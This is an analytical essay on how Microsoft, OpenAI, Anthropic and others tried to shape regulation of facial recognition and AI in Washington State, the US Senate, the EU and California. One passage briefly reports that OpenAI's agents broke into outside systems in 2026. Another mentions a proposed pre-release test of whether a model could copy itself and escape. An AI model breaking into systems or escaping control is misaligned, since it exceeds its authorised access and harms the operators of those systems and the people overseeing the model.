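Smith welcomed the law the same day in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. He thanked Nguyen and disclosed that the senator worked for Microsoft, but did not mention the company's lobbying for the bill. He quoted the final law at length, so readers can easily compare it with what he had requested in December 2018.

| Smith's request, December 2018 | Law of March 2020 | Did he get it? |
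|---|---|---|
| Vendors explain what their systems can and cannot do | Agencies publish reports on error rates and effects on privacy; vendors disclose complaints of bias | Partly, with much of the work falling on agencies |
| Vendors let outsiders test for accuracy and bias | Vendors must do this before an agency can deploy their systems | Yes, for government systems |
| People review results before consequential decisions | Agencies must ensure "meaningful human review" | Yes, for government decisions |
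| Users of the technology obey discrimination law | Agencies may not use it on people because of race, religion, political views or similar traits | Yes, in more detail |
| Businesses post conspicuous notices | No rule for businesses; agencies file a public notice of intent | No |
| Entering past a notice counts as consent | No rule for businesses | No |
| Police get a court order to track a specified person, except in emergencies | Agencies need a warrant for tracking or live identification, except in emergencies; a court order is enough for finding missing people or identifying the dead | Yes, and the rule is broader |

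Washington's law included most of the rules Smith wanted for government use of facial recognition but none of those he wanted for businesses. The omission probably did Microsoft little harm, since its commercial customers could use the technology without new duties.

The law also contains several safeguards that Smith had not requested in December 2018, such as requirements to train operators and to tell criminal defendants before trial that the authorities had used facial recognition. Microsoft supported the original text of the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 6280* (2020), which already included these safeguards, so legislators did not force them on the company.

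The negotiations extended the warrant rule to live identification. The original bill had applied it to tracking someone's movements over time and exempted a single act of recognition. But the House lost its stronger enforcement provisions. The ACLU complained that agencies could keep using a system while writing the required report, that no regulator had to approve the report, and that agencies would face no consequences for ignoring the law.

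### How much the essays can explain

Some of Smith's wording reached the bill. His December essay and the original SB 6280 both use the phrase "meaningful human review", and both call for vendors to provide an "application programming interface or other technical capability" for testing. Both also allow emergency tracking where there is "imminent danger or risk of death or serious physical injury to a person". The emergency wording resembles older federal surveillance law, so the drafters could have found it elsewhere. The testing phrase is more distinctive, so a coincidence is unlikely.

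Shared wording shows where the proposals came from, but not that the essay persuaded anyone. Microsoft had helped to draft the 2019 bill, so its lawyers could have supplied the same words directly. The original SB 6280 also defines a human reviewer as someone with authority to change the decision, a definition that is not in Smith's essay. Quartz found nearly identical language on human review in bills in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota, and Microsoft was lobbying for those too. Preference attainment, a measure of influence that compares what a group asked for with the final rule, would give Microsoft a high score in Washington, but it could not separate the effect of the essays from that of the lobbying.

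The failure in 2019 is more informative. Smith's essays were only months old and Microsoft had helped to write the bill, yet the House did not pass it. The essays had not changed by 2020, so they cannot explain why the second attempt succeeded. By then, the rules for government no longer depended on agreement about consumer privacy, the sponsor (Nguyen) was a Microsoft employee, and the Senate accepted a broader warrant rule. Nguyen's vote did not decide the 27–21 result, but a sponsor has a large say in the text that everyone else negotiates from.

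The essays probably helped Microsoft indirectly, by making regulated use look like a responsible alternative to a ban. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University told Quartz that moving before the calls for bans and stricter rules let companies "steer the conversation better". Campaigners for a moratorium may also have helped the bill, because a possible ban gave Microsoft a stronger reason to want a milder law and gave legislators a reason to act. The public record suggests that the essays announced and defended Microsoft's position, which became law mainly through drafting, lobbying and a well-placed sponsor.

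### After the law passed

Less than three months after Inslee signed the law, Microsoft went further than the law required. During the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon paused police use of its product for a year. On 11 June 2020, Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. He also said the company was not selling to them at the time, so the pledge gave up only possible future sales.

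The pledge was somewhat at odds with Smith's earlier arguments. He had called Washington's law "an early and important model", but now Microsoft would not sell to police in Washington either. In 2018 he had argued that restraint by a few companies would not solve the problem because others would keep selling. He was partly right, since Clearview AI kept supplying police forces. But within a week, three of the best-known technology companies had stopped or paused offering facial recognition to police without waiting for Congress.

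Washington's law took effect on 1 July 2021. Bills to regulate businesses' handling of personal data failed again in 2021 and 2022. The state law did not stop local governments from adopting stricter rules, and in June 2021 King County, where Microsoft has its headquarters, banned its agencies, including the sheriff's office, from using facial recognition.

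## OpenAI's call for licensing and its lobbying in Brussels, 2023–2025

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Eight days later, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act. In June, TIME published documents in which OpenAI had asked EU officials to loosen the law. OpenAI responded to the charge of hypocrisy by saying it wanted strict rules for future systems and lighter ones for the products it already sold. This explanation is fairly convincing for 2023 but harder to reconcile with Altman's Senate testimony in 2025.

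### What Altman asked the Senate for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Hendrix (2023) published the replies in *Transcript*. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He wanted safety standards that included specific tests a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

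The effect of such a plan depends on its threshold, and Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where to set it. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used to train a model, but he preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to change people's behaviour or beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Startups and open-source developers, who publish models for others to use and modify, would face lighter rules if their models fell below the threshold.

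Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said these might take a long time to arrive.

Altman did not want to slow down in the meantime. An open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He told Senator Josh Hawley that a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach, because nobody knew what should happen when the six months ended. He did expect that developers would one day find something they didn't understand and would need to stop for a while.

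On 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever took the plan further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies could deploy a model. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily. The founders also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, which would have restricted OpenAI more than anything Altman had proposed to the Senate.

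The founders opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below the threshold and compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. Six days earlier, Altman had told the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, that independent audits of models' accuracy were "very important". The two statements are compatible if he meant voluntary audits, but he did not say so to Blumenthal.

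### How senators and the press took it

Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". This is the reaction we would expect from the experiments on speaking against one's own interest. Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI who testified beside Altman, vouched for his sincerity. Blumenthal said other industries tell senators "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", but he thought the willingness he heard that day was genuine.

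The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a new federal agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want one and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Graham told her he could not understand why. Hawley worried that the industry would end up controlling a new agency, and suggested letting people sue AI companies for harm instead.

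Altman was much less definite about lawsuits than about licences. When Durbin asked about liability, Altman said he did not yet know the right answer. He told Hawley he thought people could already sue, but agreed that clearer laws would be good. Liability would have applied to ChatGPT immediately, while licensing might have started years later.

Reporters were more suspicious than the senators. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* (2023) described a "charm offensive" to get light-handed legislation. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that companies like OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply, and warned of regulatory capture. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the free-market Mercatus Center told the Washington Examiner that licensing could badly limit open-source developers,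 who were quickly catching up with OpenAI and Google.

Altman replied that regulatory capture was bad and that the rules should exempt models below the threshold. This only partly answers Riedl's worry, which becomes serious when a small competitor builds a model good enough to challenge OpenAI and so loses the exemption.

The international proposal had practical problems too. Quartz pointed out that North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency, and that OpenAI had not made clear which models would fall below its threshold.

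Congress did not take up OpenAI's licensing proposal. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules. Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that September that included licensing by an independent body, but it never became law.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The EU was much closer to passing a law. The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023, lawmakers were still deciding how to treat general-purpose models like GPT-4, which customers can use for many different tasks.

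On 24 May, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not, as Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME. He objected mainly that models like ChatGPT and GPT-4 might be labelled high-risk, and said there were technical limits to what OpenAI could do. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), he also told Reuters that the draft was overregulation but that he had heard it would be "pulled back".

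According to Courthouse News, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not up for negotiation and that there was no point in "attempting blackmail". On 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". The threat was never very believable, because leaving a market of about 450 million people would have hurt OpenAI badly. Withdrawing it after two days made OpenAI look hostile to the law and unable to do much about it.

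The documents that TIME published on 20 June described quieter and more effective lobbying. Perrigo (2023) obtained them from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the law would treat more systems as high-risk by default. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, the company argued in a seven-page white paper sent to officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

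| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and rely on labelling | No such category; providers must mark AI-generated content and tell users when they are talking to AI |
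| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |
| Let providers update systems quickly for safety reasons without a long reassessment | A new assessment after any substantial change to a high-risk system, except for changes planned and assessed in advance |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for" when the amendment was dropped. She was right about the outcome, but OpenAI may not have been solely responsible for it. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks rather than those that build general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release halfway through the process also forced lawmakers to reconsider the whole question.

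The European Parliament's June 2023 text gave these models their own category, "foundation models", with fewer duties than high-risk systems. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, which suited the French developer Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) accused large technology companies of lobbying behind closed doors to leave advanced AI unregulated.

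The three governments did not get their way. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level that most analysts thought GPT-4 had passed. Developers of these models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label, but the law still imposed binding duties on the company for its leading product. The EU based its threshold on computing power, the method Altman had called the easiest, but did not require a licence.

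### Whether the threshold removes the contradiction

An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had asked for the company's comments, that the draft had changed a great deal since September 2022, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Altman had already given Hirono a stronger defence, which is that a company can consistently want stricter rules for more dangerous systems. In Washington he proposed licences for systems that did not yet exist, while in Brussels OpenAI opposed strict duties on GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which were on sale.

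The dates support this defence. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before the hearing, so it did not ask for regulation in public and then secretly work against it. Altman had also openly criticised the high-risk label in London almost a month before TIME published the documents.

But two of Altman's answers make the distinction between present and future systems less clear. He told Hawley that one of his greatest concerns was that these models could manipulate and persuade people, with an election due the following year. Later in the hearing, he suggested to Ossoff that a model able to manipulate people should need a licence. If he expected that danger by the election, the threshold for a licence could not have been far above GPT-4.

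Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now saw a different inconsistency. He told TIME that companies say "please regulate us" and boast about their safety work, but refuse when someone proposes making that work the legal minimum. OpenAI's white paper had called its safety measures "industry-leading" and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. OpenAI could reply that the high-risk duties went well beyond what it was already doing. Even so, it could have proposed narrower binding duties, but a Commission official recalled that at the June 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

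Given the threshold, OpenAI did not flatly contradict itself, but its Senate testimony is much weaker evidence of sincerity. A company gives up very little by asking for a law that will not affect its current products and that Congress is unlikely to pass. OpenAI asked for weaker rules in the AI Act, which would have imposed costs within a few years. Durbin and Blumenthal credited Altman with inviting regulation of his business, but most of the regulation he proposed would apply only to products OpenAI did not yet have.

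### The change of position by 2025

If OpenAI wanted licensing for dangerous capabilities, its support for licensing should have grown as its models came closer to having them. For a while, Altman's position stayed roughly the same. In May 2024, he said on the *All-In* podcast that he favoured an international agency to test the most powerful systems but worried about regulatory overreach.

In March 2025, while the Trump administration was writing an AI plan, OpenAI sent the White House a submission proposing a voluntary partnership. Companies would work with the federal government on security and testing, and in return they would get relief from state AI laws. OpenAI argued that hundreds of state bills would create a patchwork of rules and weaken the United States in its competition with China. It made similar arguments in its letters on California's safety bills.

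The next month, an interviewer at the TED conference asked Altman about his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. He said he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought it was quite the right idea. He still wanted some form of external safety testing for very advanced models and suggested companies might design it themselves.

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 call for an agency to license and audit models. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of government approval before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

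Cruz's wording invited that answer, and the EU does not require approval before companies release general-purpose models. But Altman did not mention that he had once proposed tests "that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". The threshold can't explain the change either. In February 2025, OpenAI had warned in its safety report on deep research, a tool for researching complex questions, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. That is a lower bar than creating new biological agents, which he had mentioned to Ossoff, but OpenAI's models were clearly getting closer to the threshold.

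Competition with China explains only part of Altman's change in position. In 2023, he had already told Senator Welch that regulation might slow American companies and let China get ahead, and he wanted a licensing agency anyway. Perhaps he later took that risk more seriously because Chinese models had improved a great deal, or perhaps he had really lost faith in agencies. The new administration was also hostile to regulation, so a licensing proposal would have lost OpenAI political goodwill, which it had not done in 2023. The public record does not show which reason mattered most, but the change suited both OpenAI and the people then in power.

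OpenAI did accept the rules that had become law. In July 2025, it said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the requirements on general-purpose models, while Meta refused to sign.

### "Pacing" in 2026

Altman changed his emphasis again in September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. He told staff that the company was open to slowing the development of its most advanced models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). He then publicly backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* covered the employees' appeal, along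 with support from Altman and other executives for pacing AI development.

Altman described the task as walking "a narrow middle path", ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He warned against losing control of powerful systems and against letting a few organisations concentrate the power of AI. Kanchwala reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

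The evaluations, auditors and standards on Kanchwala's list closely match two of the three reforms that Altman proposed to Kennedy in 2023. The list omits the third, an agency that could take away a company's licence. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would act without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping. This is closer to what he told Hawley in 2023, when he said a time would come to pause, than to his 2025 testimony.

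Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI is pacing itself, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone. The yearly limit on capability growth that the founders suggested in 2023 would at least have given them a number to argue about. Altman also made the promise while backing a call by Anthropic, a rival, to do the same. OpenAI loses much less by slowing down if Anthropic slows down too, so the promise is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it would have been if he had made it alone.

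## Company letters on California's AI safety bills, 2024–2025

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to make AI companies guard against catastrophes caused by their most powerful models. Several companies wrote to state officials about it, and their letters soon became public. These letters are narrower than executive essays because they discuss a specific bill, and easier to check because the bill's earlier and later versions are on record. Anthropic's first letter made 15 requests, and a committee amended the bill 23 days later.

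### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The July version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The EU presumes a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that computing power. The bill would also have covered companies that heavily fine-tuned (further trained) such a model.

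Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year.

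A senior officer would have had to certify compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could have sought fines from a developer that broke the rules even if nobody was hurt. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

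The bill would not have required companies to get a licence, so in this respect it was milder than Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) made the same point about licensing and called the bill "the bare minimum" for effective regulation.

### Anthropic's 15 requests

Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own protocol, yet the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that because companies were still learning what worked, a state agency was likely to prescribe the wrong things.

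Anthropic wanted the state to rely mainly on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but they could choose what went in it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic conceded that nobody would blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, but it thought AI developers were different because they can train a model to refuse.

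The threat of a lawsuit may not make a company careful enough about a disaster whose damages would be many times what the company is worth, because it cannot pay more than that. Rules that apply before any harm occurs are meant to address this problem.

The table compares Anthropic's requests with the bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August. The six requests that Anthropic treated as major come first.

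| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Bill as passed, August 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines require harm or an imminent threat; injunctions are available for any violation | In part |
| Count the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Added | In full |
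| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold | Division abolished; the existing agency also issues guidance and regulates audits | In part |
| Drop the rule on uniform public prices | Dropped | In full |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Broader protection kept | No |
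| Expect less precise and repeatable test plans | No specific tests needed before training, but detailed records needed before release | In part |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required assessment | Exception for evaluation added | In full |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | In full |
| Exclude US military and intelligence work, and delete the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Exception only for conflicts with federal contracts; catch-all kept | In part |
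| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the state | Publication required, but redacted copies also go to the attorney general | In part |
| Remove whistleblower duties concerning contractors | Contractors can use the developer's reporting process; their workers stay protected | In part |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Minimum of $10 million, without the 10% alternative | In part |
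| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Deletion no longer named as a remedy; secure storage not added | In part |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Still 72 hours | No |

By this count, the legislature met four requests in full, eight in part and three not at all. Dario Amodei made a similar assessment in Anthropic's second letter, which he sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024). He described the new bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested, and complained about the same three refusals, on cloud customers, whistleblowers and reporting deadlines. He wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was not certain.

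Anthropic had promised in July to support the bill if it got all 15 changes, but made no commitment if it got only some. In the second letter, Amodei never asked Newsom to sign. He therefore kept his company's word, but the governor could easily disregard his favourable assessment.

### Did the amendments weaken the bill?

The group Consumer Watchdog objected that the amendments had loosened developers' legal liability, and it was right about fines. Under the July version of the bill, a developer could have been fined just for training a huge model without writing a protocol. After the amendments, the attorney general could only ask a court to order the developer to comply, unless the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic had been willing to keep enforcement against companies with no protocol, so on this point the legislature gave developers more than Anthropic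 had asked for.

The amended bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, so he had a reason to present the amendments as clarifications.

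Other changes made the bill stricter. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, auditors would face binding rules, and the public would see redacted protocols and audit reports. The July version had allowed injunctions only after harm or when a risk was imminent, but the final version dropped that condition. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, so this change may have mattered less in practice.

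The amended bill still let the attorney general seek an injunction at any time, and fines for an imminent threat. Some press reports overstated how much the amendments had weakened it. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* said the attorney general could no longer sue for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and ignored universities and open-source developers. The new $10 million minimum did protect most people who fine-tune other companies' models. But Wald's criticism was stronger for developers who release models openly, since they would still have been responsible for many of the altered versions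 that other people made.

Overall, the amendments made the bill less able to punish bad practice before an accident but more likely to expose it. Whether that improved the bill depends on how much publicity and the threat of a lawsuit can restrain a company that expects no fine.

### What the matches cannot prove

When a company requests a change and a bill is later amended to match, that is better evidence of influence than shared wording between an essay and a law, because the dates show which came first. It still doesn't show that Anthropic caused the change. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also attacked the perjury penalty, in a letter on 2 August, and Calvin credited startups and larger companies with the removal of the pricing rule.

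Even Anthropic's proposed clause about reasonable care had a precursor in the July bill, which directed the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that took account of the "rigor and quality" of a developer's protocol. Anthropic asked for the same consideration to be written directly into the law.

Wiener gave more direct evidence when he told TechCrunch that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. As the bill's sponsor, he knew why it had changed, but he was also hoping for Anthropic's endorsement at the time, which gave him a reason to credit the company generously.

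Counting matches gives the pricing rule the same weight as the power to fine companies. A company can improve its score by asking for changes that legislators already plan to make, or lower it by adding requests it expects to lose. The letters also don't show what companies said in meetings, although OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff in its letter for several months of discussion.

### The case against the bill

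OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also wrote on 21 August, to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, which federal agencies understand better than California's attorney general does. The company also warned about a patchwork of state laws and competition with China, arguments it would repeat to the White House in 2025, and said that strict rules might drive engineers out of California. Kwon accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring, and listed federal bills that OpenAI supported. He also cited an executive essay, the op-ed on AI and democracy that Altman had published in the *Washington Post* four weeks earlier.

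Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim is nearly true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but he objected to California having these powers and did not say which of the bill's duties were too strict. OpenAI asked for no amendments.

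Amodei agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, because he thought serious misuse could be possible within one to three years.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman taking his licensing plan to Congress in 2023. OpenAI had defended its conduct in Brussels by arguing that strict rules should apply only to more powerful future systems. That defence is harder to apply here, because SB 1047 was aimed mainly at models larger than those on sale, and it required safety tests and independent audits, which Altman had also proposed. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote in a public letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position.

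Meta, which publishes its Llama models for others to download and change, objected to the substance of the bill. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that developers would be liable for scenarios they could not prevent. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a Politico newsletter, reported his warning that companies would stop releasing open models and leave startups with only a few to choose from. Sherman also objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This objection resembled Anthropic's complaint that the science was too young for prescriptive rules, but Meta did not think amendments would help much, and its state policy manager called the bill "really hard" to fix.

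Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. LAist reported that more than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had already published essays against AI regulation, sent the most detailed objections. The firm argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, and that existing laws already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. It thought company officers required to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury would list every danger their lawyers could imagine, making the certificates useless. It also expected the thresholds to cover many more companies soon, because the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year.

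The last point was partly right, since growth like that quickly overtakes a fixed number of calculations. But to be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. The firm replied that many startups had raised more than that, but raising that much is different from spending it on training one model. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The July text contradicts this, because it defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with at least a set amount of computing power.

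Within two weeks of Andreessen Horowitz's letter, the amendments had removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division from the bill and added a cost threshold for fine-tuning. The firm got several of the changes it wanted even though it opposed the whole bill, which is another reason not to credit Anthropic with all the amendments.

### The bill's supporters and the veto

Elon Musk publicly backed the bill in late August (Ghaffary, 2024). The law would probably have applied to his company xAI, which was training very large models, so his support went partly against his interest. But he was suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed rules that also bound a rival.

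In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. Current staff at OpenAI and Meta were contradicting their employers' position, with little to gain and some risk to their careers. That risk makes their letter a more credible signal than most of what their companies published.

The amendments did not satisfy the eight Democratic members of Congress from California who had already urged a veto. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's underlying approach.

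Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings.

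Newsom vetoed the bill but did not accept OpenAI's main argument against it. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. On a simple measure of preference attainment, which compares only the outcome with what the company wanted, the veto would still count as a complete success for OpenAI.

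The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he pointed out that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow. Critics in the industry had mostly complained that it reached too far, and none of the main company letters had asked for tougher rules on small models.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and Senator Scott Wiener used its work in a new bill, SB 53. His office said the bill would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

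SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and begins planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It does not make developers liable for harm their models cause. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a TechCrunch interview, suggested this as one reason SB 53 was more popular than SB 1047. Its fines are also much smaller than SB 1047's, at up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold above which the main duties apply.

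Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. It repeated that federal rules would be better but said that AI would keep advancing before the federal government acted. It also praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill.

SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024 than the amended SB 1047 was. Companies write their own frameworks, the state enforces honesty about them, cloud customers face no identity checks, and most incidents must be reported within 15 days, a deadline that legislators had refused. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it leaves out shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. This was the part that could have cost Anthropic the most. Amodei had also warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies publish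 weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework help a little, but they don't stop companies from publishing weak ones.

OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not name SB 53. In it, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law grants a small part of this by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own for reporting incidents. Whether federal rules should replace state ones altogether came up again in later proposals for preemption.

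Ha (2025) reported in *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* that the Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. KQED fairly described the law in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI publicly welcomed the law's path towards agreement with federal rules.

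### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time in August, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly, to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin, who had explained the 2024 amendments, was by then general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He did not hand them over, and accused the company of using its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

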